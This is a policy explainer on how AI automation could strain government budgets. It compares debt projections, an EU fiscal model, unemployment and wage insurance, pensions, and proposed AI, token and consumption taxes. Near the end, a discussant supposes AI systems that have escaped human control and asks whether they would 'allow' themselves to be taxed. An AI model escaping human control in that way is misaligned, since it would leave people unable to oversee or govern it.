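The smaller payment matches current spending per unemployed worker, and the larger one matches the average value of a retiree's benefits. The larger payment eliminates about two-thirds of the gain from the surge.

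Ending support for displaced workers would probably reduce the debt only slightly, although Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis*, takes the report to mean that AI can reverse the rise in debt only if the government abandons them. Raising support by about $37,000 per person adds only 4 percentage points to the ratio of debt to GDP. At the same rate, the first $5,500 adds about half a point, so removing all support would leave debt at around 107% of GDP, not 100%. Most of the added debt seems to come from people no longer working and paying taxes, and helping them back into jobs would reduce the debt more than denying them benefits.

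### Where the three studies agree

In all three studies, faster growth leaves the budget in better shape than it would be without AI, even after large job losses. All three also lose about half of the potential gain, or more, once they allow for disruption or for lighter taxes on capital:

| Study | Gain in the favorable case | Gain with disruption or lighter taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues, fourth scenario, after 30 years | debt 94 points lower | debt 49 points lower |
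| Harris and colleagues, 2036 | deficit almost 5 points lower | deficit about 1.6 to 2.4 points lower |
| Yale Budget Lab, 2035 | debt 18 points lower | debt 6 to 10 points lower |

The losses have different causes, so they could add up. In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, debt ends up 49 points below the baseline instead of 94 solely because capital is taxed lightly. That figure doesn't include any new support for people. About 10 million people eventually lose their jobs in that scenario, and paying each of them $42,400 a year would cost about 1.4% of GDP in today's economy. If the cost rose evenly as jobs disappeared, it would add about 20 points to the debt over 30 years, leaving the debt only 29 points below the baseline.

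The studies agree less on whether debt would stop rising relative to GDP. The ratio stays level in Yale's full-employment case, and falls below today's level if the fourth scenario's gains are taxed at the top fifth's full average rate. It keeps rising in both studies' other cases. Harris and colleagues find that the growth rate has by far the largest effect on the deficit, and it is also the number economists know least about.

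In all of these projections, job losses come with much faster growth. "So-so" automation, which replaces workers but adds little to output, would be worse for the budget. If AI replaced 3 million workers over the next decade without raising output, supporting them at $42,400 each would push debt about 10 points above CBO's baseline by 2056, not counting the taxes they would no longer pay.

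## Would public services and benefits cost more?

Teaching, nursing and other public services would become more expensive if AI raised wages in the rest of the economy. In a recent model of the European Union, though, this adds little to government deficits, which grow mainly because tax revenue grows more slowly. The model leaves out support for people who lose their jobs, which may be the largest cost.

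### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained why services such as education keep getting more expensive even when they don't become less efficient. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each earn $50,000. Eighty of them make 100 bicycles each a year, and a 20% income tax pays the other 20 to teach. New machines then let each factory worker make 200 bicycles a year, and factory pay doubles to $100,000. Schools have to match that pay or lose their teachers. A year of teaching now costs as much as 200 bicycles instead of 100, although teachers do the same work.

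The country can still afford its schools, because everyone's taxable pay has doubled too and a 20% tax still pays for 20 teachers. The tax has to rise only if people want more teaching as they get richer. For example, hiring 22 teachers would take a 22% tax.

The example assumes that the whole gain goes into wages. If the machines' owners kept the gain, factory pay would stay at $50,000 and schools would cost no more than before, but a wage tax would also raise no more. Cost disease is therefore worst when automation raises pay, which is also when wage taxes bring in the most.

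### A model of the European Union

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, the economists Spencer Bastani, Georg Graetz, Bernat Pla and Oskar Nordström Skans estimate how the two effects would combine in the EU's 27 countries. Most of these countries tax labor more heavily than capital and pay for health care and education out of taxes. The calculation starts from a budget identity, with every item measured as a share of value added (roughly GDP before sales taxes):

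primary deficit = public services − taxes on labor − taxes on capital − taxes on private consumption − everything else

"Everything else" means other taxes minus pensions, other cash benefits and remaining spending. In the main results, it grows at the same pace as the economy.

The model has a private sector and a public-service sector, which covers public administration, defense, education, health and social work. Workers receive 46% of the value added in the private sector and 78% in public services. Machines initially do the tasks they can perform for 20% less than workers, and firms can rent as many machines as they want at a fixed price. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of private-sector tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks. Governments keep taxing labor income at 37% and both capital income and private consumption at 19.6%.

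The result depends on what happens to the amount of public services. In one version, governments provide as much as households would choose if they paid the full cost themselves. In the other, the number of school places and hospital treatments stays the same. For an economy that starts at €1,000, the model's figures work out as follows, rounded to the nearest euro:

| | Before AI | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
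|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' income | €519 | €533 | €533 |
| Capital income | €481 | €593 | €610 |
| Revenue from the three taxes | €446 | €494 | €504 |
| Cost of public services | €183 | €207 | €186 |
| Left for everything else | €263 | €287 | €319 |
| Left, as a share of value added | 26.3% | 25.5% | 27.9% |

When public services grow with demand, output rises by about 12% but the deficit worsens by 0.87% of value added. Governments have more euros left for pensions and other spending than before, but that money grows more slowly than those costs, which rise with the economy. When services stay fixed, the deficit improves by 1.54% of value added and private consumption rises by 17%, but schools and hospitals provide no more than before.

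Neither version is a forecast. Voters who could afford 17% more of everything else would probably want better hospitals too, but governments don't have to meet all of that demand. They could provide 7.3% more services without worsening the deficit, while households would choose 11.3% more.

### Why the tax base matters more than the cost disease

Slower growth in tax revenue accounts for 0.79 of the 0.87 points. Wages rise by 2.8%, while capital income rises by 23%. This moves about 4.5% of national income from labor to capital, where the tax rate is 17.4 points lower, so revenue falls by about 0.79 points relative to national income (17.4% of 4.5%). The same tax gap reduces US revenue relative to GDP when income moves from wages to profits.

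Public services become only 1.5% more expensive relative to private goods, because wages have barely risen and machines do some of the work. The cost disease therefore adds less than a tenth of a point, and public services take up almost the same share of the economy as before.

Bastani and colleagues may understate how much spending on public services would grow. They assume that people who become 10% richer want 10% more public services if prices don't change. But US health spending has risen faster than income, and if Europeans' demand for health care also grows faster than their income, public services will take up a growing share of the economy.

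The deficit can grow even when falling wages make public services cheaper, the reverse of the cost disease. If firms can't get more machines, displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks and wages fall by 9–10%. The deficit still grows by 0.47% of value added when public services follow demand.

The main result of 0.87% equals about 0.8% of GDP. The European Commission's 2024 *Ageing Report* projects that the cost of an aging population will rise by 1.2% of GDP between 2022 and 2070, so AI would add a further cost about two-thirds as large. In past decades, labor's share of income fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a shift as large as the one in the model would take 23 to 45 years. Governments could adjust taxes gradually over that time, but would find it much harder to adjust if AI caused the same shift in five years.

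### Why countries differ

In all 27 countries, the deficit is larger if services follow demand and smaller if they stay fixed. The size of the change depends mainly on how much more heavily a country taxes labor than capital, and surprisingly little on the size of its public sector. The gap between the two tax rates is about 7 points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg and 29 points in Slovakia. When services follow demand, the deficit worsens by 0.41% of value added in Luxembourg and by 1.43% in Slovakia.

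Some of the rankings depend heavily on the assumptions used. Greece has the second-largest increase in the main calculation, which counts all the income of its many self-employed people as capital income. Counting two-thirds of that income as pay for work moves Greece to 23rd.

Who owns the machines can completely change the effect on public budgets. The main results assume that Europeans own them, but European firms buy much of their AI from American companies. If foreign investors own all the capital that AI adds, and governments tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit worsens by 2.9% of value added whether public services grow with demand or stay fixed, because the new owners pay no European tax on their profits and spend their income outside Europe. If governments instead tax profits where the machines are used, the deficit worsens by 0.8% of value added when services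 grow with demand and by 0.2% when they stay fixed.

Public finances would improve if benefits grew more slowly than the economy. Pensions and other cash benefits cost EU governments 17.6% of value added in 2023. In the main scenario, that cost would fall by about 2.0% of value added if benefits rose only with prices, or by 1.5% if they rose with wages. Either saving is larger than the 0.87% by which the deficit would otherwise worsen. But pensions would buy at most 2.8% more, while the economy would be 12% larger. The US debt scenarios depend on the same kind of saving, which has the same drawback.

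### What full employment leaves out

Everyone in the European model has a job, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes their results understate the pressure on budgets.

A rough calculation suggests that the omission is large. In the €1,000 economy, workers earn €519. If 1% of them lost their jobs and governments replaced half of their pay, governments would pay €2.60 more in benefits and collect €1.90 less in labor taxes, a total of about 0.45% of value added. If 2% lost their jobs, the cost would exceed the deficit increase that the model predicts.

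### Unemployment insurance in the United States

US unemployment insurance covers less of this loss than most European systems do. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* describes programs that vary by state. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Florida and a few others can stop after 12 weeks. Payments averaged a little under $500 a week in 2025, and fewer than a third of unemployed people typically receive them.

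Unemployment insurance replaces an especially small share of well-paid workers' wages because every state caps the weekly benefit. California's maximum was $450 in 2025. A product manager there who lost a $180,000 job, like the one in the Citrini scenario, would receive about 13% of her former pay for half a year, after which the benefits would end.

The young people who have had the most trouble finding work in AI-exposed occupations often get no benefits, because people looking for a first job have no recent earnings to insure. The same is true of many people returning to work after illness or caring for a relative. The think tank Equitable Growth argues that Congress should fix this before the next big disruption, whether or not AI causes it. Excluding these people saves the government money but leaves them without benefits to support their spending.

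Health insurance adds to the problem, since many Americans get it through their employer. Edwards (2026) calls it the main obstacle to any long-term support for the unemployed. People who lose a job can usually keep their employer's plan for a while, but they have to pay the employer's share as well as their own. The average family plan cost almost $27,000 in 2025, according to the health research group KFF. That is more than the average unemployment benefit would total if it lasted a full year.

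Employers pay for unemployment insurance through a payroll tax, and those that lay off more people usually pay a higher rate afterward. This makes it a little like the automation tax described earlier. But the federal part applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, and states cap their own rates, so the tax is too small to change many decisions about AI.

### Wage insurance and Litan's plan

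Unemployment insurance stops when a worker finds a job, even one that pays much less. Wage insurance covers part of the difference between the old wage and the new one. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) presents wage insurance as a way to help lower-paid workers move quickly into new jobs.

Until 2022, the US had a small wage insurance program for people aged 50 and over who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It paid half of the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Those old enough to qualify went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the program paid for itself. But these workers were looking for jobs when most employers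 were still hiring. If jobs were scarce, the insurance might only help one displaced worker get a job that another would have taken.

Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) sets out a plan to protect workers from disruption caused by AI, including its cost. In 2001, Litan and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed paying displaced workers half of their lost wages, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years after they lost their jobs.

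The cost of such insurance depends on how much workers earned before and how quickly they find new jobs. The following estimates are for a million workers who each used to earn $100,000, with an unemployment benefit of $480 a week:

| Cost to the government | Per worker | Per million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits for 26 weeks | $12,500 | $12.5 billion |
| Unemployment benefits for a full year | $25,000 | $25 billion |
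| Wage insurance for a year, covering half the gap after a move to a $75,000 job | $12,500 | $12.5 billion |
| Federal taxes lost in a year without work | $28,000 | $28 billion |
| Federal taxes lost in a year at $75,000 | $9,000 | $9 billion |

If all of them spent six months unemployed and then took jobs at $75,000, the total cost would be just under $40 billion in the first year and about $20 billion in the second. Roughly half of the first-year cost would be lost taxes, which the government would bear even if it offered no support. In the most severe scenario of Dynan and colleagues, about ten million workers lose their jobs. If that happened all at once, the first-year cost would be 1.3% of GDP.

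Under Litan and Kletzer's $10,000 limit, wage insurance for a million of these workers would cost at most $10 billion a year. At that cost, it would be affordable even for several million people. But wage insurance pays nothing to people without wages, so it would be inadequate if many of them found no job.

Costs would also rise if the government couldn't tell which layoffs AI had caused and covered everyone who was laid off. An ordinary year has roughly 20 million layoffs and discharges. If only two million of those workers took a similar pay cut, wage insurance without a cap would cost $25 billion a year before AI displaced anyone. Covering everyone would be simpler than following the old trade program, which required officials to confirm that foreign trade had caused each layoff. Equitable Growth (2026) concludes from such programs that help has to arrive quickly and match the scale of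 the disruption.

The timing of layoffs could be a bigger problem than the average cost. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. Benefits would then cost the most just as tax revenue was falling. The article also praises Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, under which the government replaces part of the pay employees lose when their hours are cut. That worked well in 2009, when demand for German exports dropped and later recovered. It would be less useful for workers whose hours never recovered because AI had taken over their tasks.

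### Would benefits keep people out of work?

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and the former senator Phil Gramm oppose a larger safety net, arguing that such programs have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. If suitable jobs are available, delays in returning to work are expensive. Each extra month that a million people who had earned $100,000 a year spend on benefits costs the government about $2 billion in payments and more than $2 billion in lost taxes.

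Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, reports that research generally finds only limited effects of generous support on work. She adds that the concern about support discouraging work matters less if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy, since people can't take jobs that don't exist. If unemployment rises only briefly, she proposes that the government insure workers against lost income and help them change occupations. If it stays high, she proposes that the government guarantee people an income and focus less on getting them into jobs.

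Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping job losses would require policies beyond unemployment insurance. A benefit that lasts 26 weeks suits a worker who needs a few months to find a job, but not one whose occupation has disappeared.

### Savings inside government

AI could also make government cheaper to run, although the direct savings in the European model are small. Automating 2.5% of public-service tasks, and saving a little over 20% on each, cuts the cost of public services by about 0.5%, or roughly 0.1% of value added.

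Automating public services faster doesn't prevent the deficit from growing in the model either. If private-sector automation is the same as before and public services don't automate at all, the deficit worsens by 0.83% of value added. If public services automate as much as the private sector, it worsens by 0.92%. The extra automation raises output without raising wages, so all the new income goes to capital. People are richer and want more services, but governments collect relatively little tax on the extra income. The savings do reduce the deficit if governments keep the amount of services fixed.

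AI that helps public employees without replacing them is better for the budget. If it lets a doctor see more patients or a teacher prepare lessons faster, each service costs less and no income moves from labor to capital. In the model, this improves the budget even when services grow with demand. Swedish research cited by Bastani and colleagues found less scope for AI to improve efficiency in welfare services than in other industries, but the gap was smaller in 2022 than in 2013.

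A government that replaces its own employees with AI saves less than a company does. If a public agency replaces a $100,000 employee with a $30,000 AI system, the agency saves $70,000. But if the employee then spends a year without work, governments lose about $28,000 in taxes and pay $12,500 in unemployment benefits, which reduces the net saving to $29,500. Governments save the full $70,000 only after the employee finds a similar job.

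The US federal government also has relatively little payroll to cut. It spends most of its money on pensions, health care, defense and interest, and only about 5% on its civilian employees. Even if AI reduced that payroll by 20%, total spending would fall by about 1%. State and local governments could save more because they employ most teachers and police officers, but those jobs are harder to automate.

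### Pensions that depend on wages

In many countries, contributions from today's workers pay the pensions of today's retirees. Such a system balances when:

contribution rate × average wage × number of workers = average pension × number of retirees

With a contribution rate of 12% and three workers for each retiree, the average pension can be 36% of the average wage. If the number of workers fell by 6%, the average pension would have to drop to about 34% of the average wage, or the contribution rate would have to rise to 12.8%.

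If pensions follow wages, as they do in this formula, a lower labor share doesn't by itself unbalance the pension system, because contributions and pensions grow at the same pace even when profits grow faster. Retirees and workers both fall behind the owners of capital. A deficit appears when fewer people pay in, or when wages fall and the government still owes pensions based on earlier, higher wages. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that displacement could reduce the number of people who pay into Social Security and Medicare.

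Social Security is also vulnerable because its formula for new pensions depends on the average pay of people who have jobs. If 5% of workers lost their jobs and everyone else's pay rose by 5%, total pay would hardly change, and neither would contributions. But the formula would make new pensions about 5% more generous. People with several years out of work would receive smaller pensions, which would offset part of the increase. Contributions would fall if the raises went mainly to people already earning more than the $184,500 limit on taxable pay.

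Social Security has its own fund, which gets about nine-tenths of its income from payroll taxes. Under current law it can't pay out more than it has, and forecasters expect its reserves to run out in the early 2030s. An AI boom could improve the overall federal budget through taxes on profits and capital gains and still leave Social Security short of money. Congress would then have to transfer money from the general budget, raise payroll taxes or let pensions fall.

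Pension funds that own shares are in a better position. Dutch workplace pension funds hold assets worth more than the country's annual GDP, so Dutch retirees would benefit from rising profits even if wages stagnated. But the funds could lose money if AI shares turn out to be overvalued.

### Official assessments outside the US

A 2024 International Monetary Fund staff paper, *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, recommends that governments prepare for both a gradual transition and a highly disruptive one.

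In November 2025, Britain's budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), said that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). The OBR called the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of the decade. That same month, it lowered its forecast of productivity growth by 0.3 points a year, which alone reduced expected tax revenue in 2029–30 by £16 billion. At the same ratio, an extra 0.8 points a year would raise over £40 billion a year after a similar period, provided the new income were taxed as heavily as income is today.

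That condition may not hold in Britain. City AM's *Britain's most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill* reports that finance and related professional services generated £110.2 billion in tax in 2024, or 12.3% of all receipts. AI can do many tasks in these industries. If it made their employees more productive, receipts could rise quickly, but if it replaced them, the Treasury would lose income tax from some of the country's best-paid workers.

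In August 2025, a member of Parliament asked the Treasury whether it planned to commission a study of AI's effect on public finances from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The minister Lucy Rigby replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the OBR decides independently what to include in its yearly report on long-term risks. According to HRreview's *Treasury watchdog warns higher taxes risk hitting labour supply*, the OBR expects an aging population, health care, state pensions, defense and the transition to net zero emissions to put growing pressure on public finances over the next 50 years. It also warns that Britain's tax burden is already heading for a historic high, and that raising it much further could discourage people from working.

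## Which taxes would still raise money, and what would they do to jobs?

Broad taxes on consumption and on unusually high profits could replace much of the money governments now collect from wages, but they would do little to keep people in their jobs. Taxes on AI could save some jobs, but at the rates US politicians have proposed, they would raise little money and leave most automation profitable.

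Some people want to tax AI to replace lost revenue, some to slow displacement, and some to give the public a share of AI companies' profits. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that these aims can conflict. A tax that slows displacement by sharply reducing the use of AI leaves little AI to tax, so it would raise little revenue.

### What each tax does to one job

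In the earlier example, an employer replaces a $100,000 worker with a $30,000 AI system and keeps the $70,000 saving as profit. If the worker finds no other job, the federal government loses about $28,000 a year. The table shows what four taxes would collect in return. It also covers a "so-so" system that costs $95,000. It assumes that AI suppliers pass the whole tax on to employers, and it ignores integration costs:

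| Tax | If the AI costs $30,000 | If the AI costs $95,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of AI sales | $900, and the employer still switches | $2,850, and the employer still switches |
| 10% of AI sales | $3,000, and the employer still switches | nothing, because the employer keeps the worker |
| 21% of the employer's saving | $14,700, and the employer still switches | $1,050, and the employer still switches |
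| $30,000 per automated job | $30,000, and the employer still switches | nothing, because the employer keeps the worker |

The 3% tax recovers about a thirtieth of the lost revenue and doesn't change either decision to automate. The 10% tax saves the job only when AI is barely cheaper than the worker. This may be the best kind of automation to prevent, since the employer gains just $5,000 from it while the government loses $28,000. But if the worker would soon have found another job, the tax only keeps her doing work that AI could do for less.

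A tax on AI sales would have to exceed 233% to stop the employer from buying the $30,000 system, and it would then raise no revenue.

### Why taxes on wages run out

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how governments should raise money as AI takes over more of the economy. They start with the most that a tax on labor could raise. Higher rates bring in more from each dollar of pay, but people also work less, so beyond some rate revenue falls. At the best rate for raising money:

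labor-tax revenue ÷ output = labor share ÷ (1 + ε × labor share)

The symbol ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Labor share | Rate that raises the most | Most that labor taxes can raise | Revenue from a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% of output | 18% of output |
| 30% | 87% | 26% of output | 9% of output |
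| 10% | 95% | 9.5% of output | 3% of output |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% of output | 0.3% of output |

As capital's share of income approaches 100%, labor tax revenue approaches zero, even if the government takes almost all of everyone's pay. That is a long way off. All US taxes together raise about 25% of GDP, and labor taxes alone could in theory raise that much until the labor share fell below 29%. But at that point the tax rate would be close to 90%, which no government would want to rely on.

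As in the extreme scenario that Tabarrok discusses, revenue in dollars could still hold up if the economy grew fast enough.

### Why economists turn to consumption

Korinek and Lockwood would replace most of the lost revenue by taxing what people buy. A constant tax on consumption has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. With a 25% sales tax, a worker who earns and spends $50,000 can buy $40,000 worth of goods, the same as under a 20% wage tax. Someone living on $500,000 of savings can buy $400,000 worth of goods, but a wage tax would have collected nothing from him. This difference becomes very important when most income comes from capital.

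They prefer a consumption tax to a tax on income from capital because it doesn't penalize people for waiting to spend. If a saver puts away $1,000 at 5% interest, she has about $7,040 after 40 years. A 25% sales tax takes the same fraction of her money whether she spends it now or later. A 20% tax on each year's interest would leave her with about $4,800 before she bought anything, roughly a third less. People who expect to lose that much may save less, which leaves the economy with fewer machines.

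Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that replacing every US tax with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%, because Americans consume about two-thirds of their income. High rates encourage people to hide sales or do more for themselves. A household might wash dishes by hand, for example, because the government taxes dishwashers but not spare time. Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept some tax on capital income if governments can't raise consumption taxes high enough.

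In their model, everyone works as much as they want and every product sells, so it can't show whether a consumption tax would worsen a slump. The tax probably would if it took money from people who spend nearly everything they earn, unless the government gave the money back.

### Normal returns and economic rents

Korinek and Lockwood would also tax economic rents heavily. An economic rent is any profit above the normal return, which is the return needed to make an investment worthwhile.

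Suppose investors will pay for a $100 million data center only if it earns them at least $8 million a year after tax. Before tax, one project would earn $20 million a year and another $9 million. A 50% tax on all profit would leave investors $10 million from the first and $4.5 million from the second, so they would build only the first, and the government would collect $10 million a year. With a 90% tax on only each project's profit above $8 million, investors would build both, and the government would collect $11.7 million.

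In practice it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for taking risks. If ten AI startups cost $100 million each and nine fail, the tenth has to return $1 billion for investors to get their money back. A tax on its "excess" profit that gave no relief for the nine losses could make the whole group a bad investment.

A corporate tax can exempt the normal return automatically by letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. At a 21% rate, a $100 machine then costs the company $79 after tax. If the machine earns $8 a year, the company keeps $6.32, which is still 8% of what it paid. In effect, the government puts in 21% of the money and receives 21% of the profit.

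Since July 2025, US law has let companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately. It also lets them deduct interest on loans, and the two deductions together can turn the tax on a debt-funded machine into a subsidy. By this reasoning, Congress should limit the interest deduction before it ends the immediate deduction for equipment. Senator Mark Warner's bill would instead end the immediate deduction for data centers.

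Analysts also disagree about whether the tax code favors machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US taxed labor at about 25% and equipment and software at about 5%. Michel replies in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that companies also deduct wages in the year they pay them, so an immediate deduction for machines treats the two alike. That is true of the employer's income tax, but employers also owe payroll tax on wages, which they don't owe on machines.

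The federal corporate income tax raises no money from the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because they aren't yet profitable, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

### If the owners don't consume

A consumption tax raises little if the people who own AI reinvest nearly everything they earn. Korinek and Lockwood study an extreme case in which an AI system owns all the capital, uses part of the output for its own purposes and reinvests the rest. People then have only what the government collects in taxes. The same problem could arise with human owners who already buy everything they want.

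Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's choice to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate on the AI system's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, however fast the capital grows. Economists often put that discount rate at about 4%. With a different assumption about how people value future consumption, and capital growing 20% a year before tax, the best tax rate rises to about 11%. It makes sense to take more now in that case because people would be so much richer later.

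The economist Matthew Weinzierl responded to an earlier draft at a National Bureau of Economic Research workshop. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he doubts that people could tax AI systems that had escaped human control. "Why would the TAI [transformative AI] 'allow' us to tax its 'owners'", he asks. He thinks taxing capital would be easy if people were still in charge, since most countries already do it and a very rich society could afford to lose some investment. He adds that such taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that standard tax models leave out.

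Weinzierl agrees that governments will probably tax consumption more, but doesn't think they need to prepare much for it. Most rich countries already have a national sales tax, and if AI makes everyone much richer, fairly low rates could pay for public services. He worries more about people without work. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone gets the same cash payment, but Weinzierl would rather subsidize work, including meaningful work that pays little today.

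They disagree about whether work is valuable apart from the pay. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs in which tying payments to work helps only if work has benefits that people don't take into account, such as friendships or political stability. Otherwise people are better off choosing for themselves whether to work.

### Taxes on tokens, chips and robots

Most political proposals tax AI more directly. A token is a small piece of text or other data that a model processes or produces, and AI companies often charge by the token. Compute taxes apply to the chips and data centers that run AI. The main options differ in how easily companies could avoid them:

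| What the government taxes | How companies could avoid it | Effect on the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Count tokens differently, or use foreign models | Makes every use more expensive |
| Computing power | Build data centers abroad, or write more efficient software | Slows construction and training |
| Robots | Redesign or relabel machines | Slows purchases of machines |
| Profits | Move patents abroad, or borrow more | Discourages some investment |
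| Economic rents | Move profits abroad, or exaggerate costs | Very little, if the government measures rents correctly |
| Consumption | Hide sales | Very little |

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarizes the writer Dave Friedman's criticisms of a tax on the number of tokens. Friedman notes that AI companies design the software that divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing what the model does. He also says prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year. If a million tokens cost $10, a tax of $1 per million tokens is 10%. After a 200-fold fall in price, the same tokens would cost 5 cents, and the tax would be 2,000%. Taxing a percentage of sales avoids both problems.

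Robots are also hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked, "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A factory could count a production line as one machine or as fifty.

Korinek and Lockwood support token taxes only on final consumers, such as people who pay for a chatbot at home. They would exempt businesses, because taxing what companies use in production can lead them to choose more expensive methods, as the 10% tax does with the $95,000 system. The exemption would also let employers replace workers without paying the tax, so politicians who want to slow layoffs propose taxing business use. Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow, for example, would tax commercial uses of AI and spend the money on apprenticeships.

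There is a reasonable case for taxing businesses' use of automation when governments can't easily help the people it harms. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2022) models an economy where robots replace routine workers who can't change occupations. A robot tax protects these workers' wages, so it is worth having while they are working. Once they retire, the best tax is zero, because younger workers have had the chance to choose other occupations. The argument for ending the tax is less convincing for AI that can do many kinds of skilled work, since young people may not know which occupations are safe.

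In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used evidence on how industrial robots had affected US wages to estimate that the best tax would be 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. They also showed that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. A tax that low wouldn't stop a $30,000 system from replacing the $100,000 worker. Their result supports a small tax that prevents some so-so automation, but gives little support to one meant to stop displacement in general.

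### When the profits are abroad

Countries that import AI can also lose tax revenue when profits are moved abroad. Suppose the British branch of an American AI company has sales of £100 million and costs of £60 million, and pays its parent £40 million for the right to use the model. The fee is deductible, so the branch has no profit for Britain to tax.

Wossnig simulates an economy in this position. Foreign companies own the AI and charge well above its cost, and the resulting rent is about 13% of the country's output. Each tax produces a very different result in the long run:

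| Policy | Yearly revenue | Foreign owners' share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on automation | none | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% of output | 64% |
| 10% tax on AI sales | 3.7% of output | 51% |
| 30% tax on fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0% of output | 40% |

The robot tax is easy to collect, because a robot has to be where it works, but it misses most of the rent. Taxing sales reaches the rent no matter where the company reports its profit. In the British example, the 10% tax on sales would raise £10 million, and the 30% tax on fees would raise £12 million.

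The ranking of the taxes is more reliable than the revenue and ownership figures, which both depend on strong assumptions. The revenue figures apply to an economy that is already heavily automated, since a 10% tax can raise 3.7% of output only if AI sales equal about 37% of output. The ownership figures depend on the assumption that foreign owners spend their rent buying up the country's capital. The owners could spend it on the country's exports instead, and Wossnig finds that allowing for trade turns the single ownership figure into a wide range.

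Britain would also face political limits. Its 2% tax on digital services has already angered the US government, and tax treaties restrict how much it can tax fees sent abroad.

The US is in the opposite position, because many of the owners live there. In Wossnig's simulation, domestic ownership keeps the rent in the country but makes wealth more unequal than foreign ownership would. A wealth tax can reach these owners, but not owners who live abroad. But a country that hosts AI companies has more to lose if they leave. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned that if the US taxed AI, development would slow or move elsewhere. The risk is greatest with a tax on American AI companies or data centers. A tax on sales to American customers would also apply to foreign companies, so a company couldn't avoid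 it by moving abroad.

### What politicians and companies propose

Members of Congress put forward several of these taxes in 2026, and none has become law:

| Main sponsor | Tax | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar, Texas Democrat | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher, rising with unemployment | Public jobs, for example in child care and construction |
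| Sen. Mark Kelly, Arizona Democrat | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and "excess profits" | Job programs and higher unemployment benefits |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders, Vermont independent | One-time tax, paid in shares, that gives the public half of each large AI company | Dividends for Americans, and services such as health care |
| Sen. Ron Wyden, Oregon Democrat | Tax on data center operators' sales, and fewer tax breaks | Help for workers displaced by AI |
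| Rep. Andrea Salinas, Oregon Democrat | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by data centers | Housing, public lands and infrastructure |

Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on August 6 with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and the House sent it to two committees. The starting rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Because the rates depend on unemployment, nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. But an ordinary recession would also raise the tax, just when AI investment might be helping to support demand. Spending the money on public jobs would offset some of that harm.

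Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it in September (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and guarantee unemployed people at least 75% of their old pay for 26 weeks. If payments were uncapped, 26 weeks of support for a million people who had each earned $100,000 a year would cost $37.5 billion, more than the fund's starting money.

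Wyden had published only a draft by August, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which might pay for local projects but would hardly affect the federal budget.

Some AI executives accept new taxes in principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested redistributing 3% of the revenue from using models. He called this a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it is against his financial interest. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10% tax on its use of tokens.

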